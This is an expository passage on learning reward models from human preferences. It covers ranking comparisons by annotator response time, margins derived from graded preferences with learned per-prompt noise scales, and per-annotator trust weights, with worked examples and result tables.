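A formula that converts response times into utility fails if annotators work at different speeds. ResponseRank, the method of Kaufmann and colleagues, therefore uses only the order of the times, and only among similar comparisons. The developer groups the comparisons, for example by annotator, and sorts each group from fastest to slowest. The reward model then learns to assign larger reward differences to the faster choices in each group. Any other indicator of preference strength can replace response time if it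 rises or falls with strength within each group.

If $g_1, \dots, g_n$ are the model's gaps between chosen and rejected responses, in order from the strongest preference to the weakest, training maximises

$$\prod_{j=1}^{n} \frac{e^{g_j}}{1 + e^{g_j} + \dots + e^{g_n}}.$$

This is the Plackett–Luce probability of the observed order, with a dummy entry added at the bottom. The dummy's gap of zero contributes the 1 in each denominator. The dummy also pushes the other gaps above zero, so the model learns which response won as well as how strongly.

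Suppose a group has two comparisons. If the model gives a reward gap of 2 to the faster choice and 1 to the slower, the loss is 0.72. If it swaps the two gaps, the loss is 1.53. The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss is 0.44 in both cases. When a group has only one comparison, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry, so a developer can mix comparisons with and without response times.

Kaufmann and colleagues write that the method has the same identifiability as Bradley–Terry, with utilities fixed up to a shift. The unit again comes from an assumed amount of noise, here in the order of the response times. The same formula has to fit both the times and the choices, so if the times are noisier, the fitted utility gaps can poorly predict how often people choose each response.

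They also rely on a 1955 result by Patrick Suppes and Muriel Winet, which shows that the order of all utility differences identifies utilities up to shift and scale under certain conditions. The set of items must be rich enough to include options roughly midway between others, differences must add up consistently, and no difference can be infinitely larger than another. The measured order must also match the true one. A few answers would give only inequalities between utility differences, as in Debreu's theorem about choice frequencies.

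One annotator's group can include comparisons from many prompts, so the order of response times can help put reward gaps from different prompts in a common unit. It cannot set a common zero, because prompt-specific constants still cancel in each gap.

Kaufmann and colleagues first tested the method on simulated data, with 50 training comparisons and five groups of different speeds. They measured the correlation between the sizes of the true and fitted gaps, which does not depend on the unit. The table gives that correlation and the accuracy on new pairs.

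| Simulated choices | Bradley–Terry | ResponseRank | ResponseRank without groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.53 / 77.7% | 0.67 / 82.1% | 0.42 / 73.3% |
| Bradley–Terry noise | 0.53 / 76.9% | 0.68 / 80.8% | 0.38 / 71.0% |
| Drift-diffusion | 0.50 / 76.3% | 0.56 / 77.7% | 0.33 / 69.9% |

ResponseRank matched Bradley–Terry's accuracy with 61% to 83% of the data. Comparing response times across groups gave worse results than ignoring the times. A model that converted times into gaps with the correct formula did slightly better than ResponseRank on the first two kinds of data when all groups had the same speed. When speeds differed, its correlation fell from about 0.7 to 0.24 or less.

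### Times and ratings from real annotators

The results on real comparisons were much less favourable to response times. Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models with 8 billion parameters on MultiPref, which records each annotator's time and whether the preference was slight or clear. The table shows average scores on RewardBench 2 over 30 runs.

| Signal used to order the comparisons | Score |
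|---|---|
| None (Bradley–Terry) | 52.6% |
| Random order | 47.7% |
| Response time | 47.2% |
| Stated strength | 53.2% |
| Agreement among four annotators | 55.6% |

Response times were no more useful than a random order. They included time spent writing justifications and filling in other ratings, and they depended heavily on the length of the text. For a typical annotator, response time had a correlation of 0.47 with text length but only −0.08 with agreement among annotators. A dataset with simple, timed choices might give a better result, but developers can't assume that the times they already have measure preference strength.

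The gain from stated strength was small enough to be due to chance ($p = 0.41$). Strength had only two grades, and many comparisons could not be paired with one that the same annotator had graded differently.

Agreement worked best, but it is a different kind of evidence because it is mostly a choice frequency. It requires four annotations of each pair and gives clear preferences more weight than slight ones. Kaufmann and colleagues report that this version matched Bradley–Terry with about 30% fewer pairs, but the Bradley–Terry model used only one annotation per pair, so the annotators' work did not decrease. The ranking loss seemed to help, since using the same agreement scores as target probabilities in the Bradley–Terry loss improved performance by only 0.5 points.

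These results support the main objection to cardinal feedback, that measures of strength have their own noise and mean different things for different people. One annotator's "slight" may be another's "clear". Fatigue, caution and reading speed affect response times. Kaufmann and colleagues also cite evidence that people sometimes take longer over options they value highly but find hard to reconcile. A fast choice may show only that the difference was easy to spot, as with a typo. Willingness to pay avoids that last problem because it measures what the difference is worth, but it depends on how each labeler uses money.

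A noisy signal can still be useful. When Kaufmann and colleagues shuffled some of the agreement scores, the method still beat Bradley–Terry at moderate levels of noise, but did worse than Bradley–Terry when half the scores were shuffled. Ranking only two comparisons at a time was more robust. Whether an extra measure is worth collecting therefore depends on how noisy it is, which a developer can test on a small sample before paying for a large one.

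### Grades with fixed boundaries

Grades can identify the scale of the noise if their boundaries are known, as in the model of Zhang and colleagues. Suppose annotators say they prefer A when its perceived advantage exceeds 0, and that they *clearly* prefer it when the advantage exceeds 1. With logistic noise of scale $s$, the log odds of preferring A are $\text{gap}/s$, and the log odds of clearly preferring it are $(\text{gap} - 1)/s$. Subtracting the second from the first leaves $1/s$.

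Suppose the boundary for a clear preference is a reward gap of 1. If 73% of annotators prefer A and 50% clearly prefer it, the gap and the noise scale are both about 1. If the share who clearly prefer A is 62% instead, both are about 2. The grades therefore distinguish a small gap with little noise from a large gap with a lot of noise, even though A is chosen equally often in both cases. The arithmetic is the same as for two anchor labels, and the method fails if the boundary moves from one prompt to the next.

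This calculation needs many annotators per pair. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, work with one overall grade from 1 to 3 for each comparison, and allow the noise to differ between prompts. They turn the grade into a *margin* $m$, a known amount that they subtract from the gap. The score for a comparison in which $a$ beat $b$ is

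$$t_{ab} = \frac{r(a) - r(b) - m_{ab}}{q},$$

where $q$ is the noise scale for the prompt. Without margins, multiplying the rewards and $q$ by the same constant would change nothing. Khorasani and colleagues prove that the scores determine $q$ and all the compared gaps if and only if no set of numbers $h$, one per response, satisfies $m_{ab} = h(a) - h(b)$ for every comparison.

Three responses show what this means. The gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C always equals the gap between A and C, so the rewards cancel around the loop:

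$$t_{AB} + t_{BC} - t_{AC} = -\frac{m_{AB} + m_{BC} - m_{AC}}{q}.$$

The equation gives $q$ unless the margins cancel too, in which case both sides are zero and $q$ could be anything. Suppose the true gaps are 2, 1 and 3 and the true noise scale is 2. The table shows whether the scores would also fit a noise scale of 1.

| Margins (AB, BC, AC) | Scores | Gaps if $q = 1$ | Do these gaps add up? |
|---|---|---|---|
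| 1, 1, 2 | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 1.5, 1, 2.5 | Yes |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.5, 0, 1 | 1.5, 1, 2 | No |

Margins of 1, 1 and 2 are consistent with a noise scale of either 1 or 2, but margins of 1, 1 and 1 are consistent only with a noise scale of 2.

Under this condition, if annotators' grades were exactly proportional to the true gaps, the margins would always cancel and the theorem would never identify the scale. This is because the model treats a margin as a threshold the gap has to exceed, not as a measurement of the gap. A developer who trusted the grades as measurements could fit the gaps to them directly, as Whitfill and Slocum do with payments.

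The theorem also assumes that the scores are known, but annotators supply only a choice and a grade. Even with known scores, it would rarely apply. Of the 22,756 prompts in HelpSteer3 with usable comparisons, 22,112 have only one distinct pair of responses. Excluding stray records that compare a response with itself, the margins satisfy the condition for 12 prompts in HelpSteer3 and none in HelpSteer2.

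Khorasani and colleagues therefore train one network on all prompts together to predict $q$ from the prompt. They first train five auxiliary language models, each on four-fifths of the prompts, and check how far each model's implicit reward gaps on the remaining prompts exceed or fall short of the margins. The network assigns a larger $q$ to the kinds of prompt where the gaps tend to fall short. It keeps $q$ between 0.5 and 2, with the geometric mean set to 1 by convention. Because $q$ also reflects errors in the auxiliary models, they do not claim that it measures annotators' noise. They prove that differences in how much response length varies can alone make the fitted scales differ, so they also try dividing each response's implicit reward by its length.

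The table shows how often models with 8 billion parameters beat ordinary DPO on HelpSteer3 prompts, according to a Skywork reward model.

| Training method | 400 prompts | 800 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Margins | 58.1% | 54.8% |
| Margins and learned scale | 59.4% | 55.8% |
| Margins and length normalisation | 62.0% | 56.6% |
| Margins, length normalisation and learned scale | 68.0% | 65.3% |

On the 800 prompts, the full method beat the version without the learned scale 57.7% of the time in direct comparisons, with a 95% interval of 54.3% to 61.0%. It also had a higher win rate on a benchmark that corrects for length, 21.6% against 17.8%. Adjusting for the prompt therefore seems to help training, at least when length is normalised too. However, each result comes from one training run, and the auxiliary models require extra computation. The experiments don't show that the network recovered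 the noise scale of any prompt.

Khorasani and colleagues found that the grades are informative. In HelpSteer3 pairs where all but one of the annotators agreed on the better response, they checked whether the remaining annotator chose the same one. That annotator agreed 96.4% of the time when the others had given weak grades, and 100% of the time when they had given medium or strong ones. Either larger gaps between the responses or lower noise would produce this pattern, so the test cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

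### Annotators of differing reliability

Knowing who made each choice is another source of information. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, give each annotator $k$ a trust weight $\alpha_k$:

$$P_k(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_k (r(a) - r(b))}}.$$

A large positive weight means the annotator follows the shared reward consistently, zero means the choices are random, and a negative weight means the annotator tends to pick the worse option. Reversing a negatively weighted annotator's choices turns them into useful data.

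Suppose one annotator picks A over B 73% of the time and another does so 88% of the time. The log odds are about 1 and 2, so the second annotator's weight is twice the first's. These log odds fit a reward gap of 1 with weights 1 and 2, or a gap of 2 with weights 0.5 and 1. They also fit a gap of −1 with weights −1 and −2, which would make B the better answer and both annotators unreliable.

Hosseini and colleagues prove that these are the only ambiguities, apart from a shift, if the comparisons overlap enough. A chain of comparisons must connect all the items, and a chain of shared pairs with unequal rewards must connect all the annotators whose weights are not zero. Any two solutions are then related by

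$$r' = a\,r + b, \qquad \alpha_k' = \alpha_k / a,$$

where $a$ can be any number except zero. Without shared pairs, more stays open. If the first annotator compares only A with B and the second compares only B with C, a larger gap between B and C is indistinguishable from a more reliable second annotator.

To remove the free scale, the method first limits each weight to between −1 and 1, then divides all the weights by the largest absolute value. The limit alone does not fix the scale, because weights of 0.25 and 0.5 with a gap of 4 fit the example as well as weights of 0.5 and 1 with a gap of 2. After the division, the weight with the largest absolute value is 1 or −1, and only the shift and the sign remain undetermined. The division also makes the most consistent annotator's noise the unit of reward. This is a convention, like setting $s = 1$ in the Bradley–Terry model, and does not measure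 that annotator's noise.

The sign matters more than the unit, because training a policy on the wrong sign would steer it toward the worst outcomes. Hosseini and colleagues determine the sign by assuming that reliable annotators outnumber those who reverse their choices. They start with equal weights and a reward of zero everywhere, so the first training step follows the majority. In 200 simulated runs with three reliable annotators and one who reversed the choices, the method always found the right sign. When training started from large random rewards instead, it found the right sign in only 36% of runs. With one reliable annotator and three who reversed the choices, the method always found the wrong sign.

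The theorem did not apply to these simulations because no two annotators compared the same pair. The simulated annotators were instead linked by a shared reward function, and they followed the assumed model exactly. With real people, a negative weight may reflect a difference in taste. If three-quarters of annotators like detailed answers and the rest prefer short ones, the method could treat the minority as adversaries and reverse their preferences.

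A trust weight also reflects both an annotator's consistency and their strength of feeling. An annotator who cares twice as much about every difference makes the same choices as one who cares an ordinary amount but has half the noise. Response times don't separate the two, because some people may work faster than others. Stated payments don't either, because a richer annotator may offer more.
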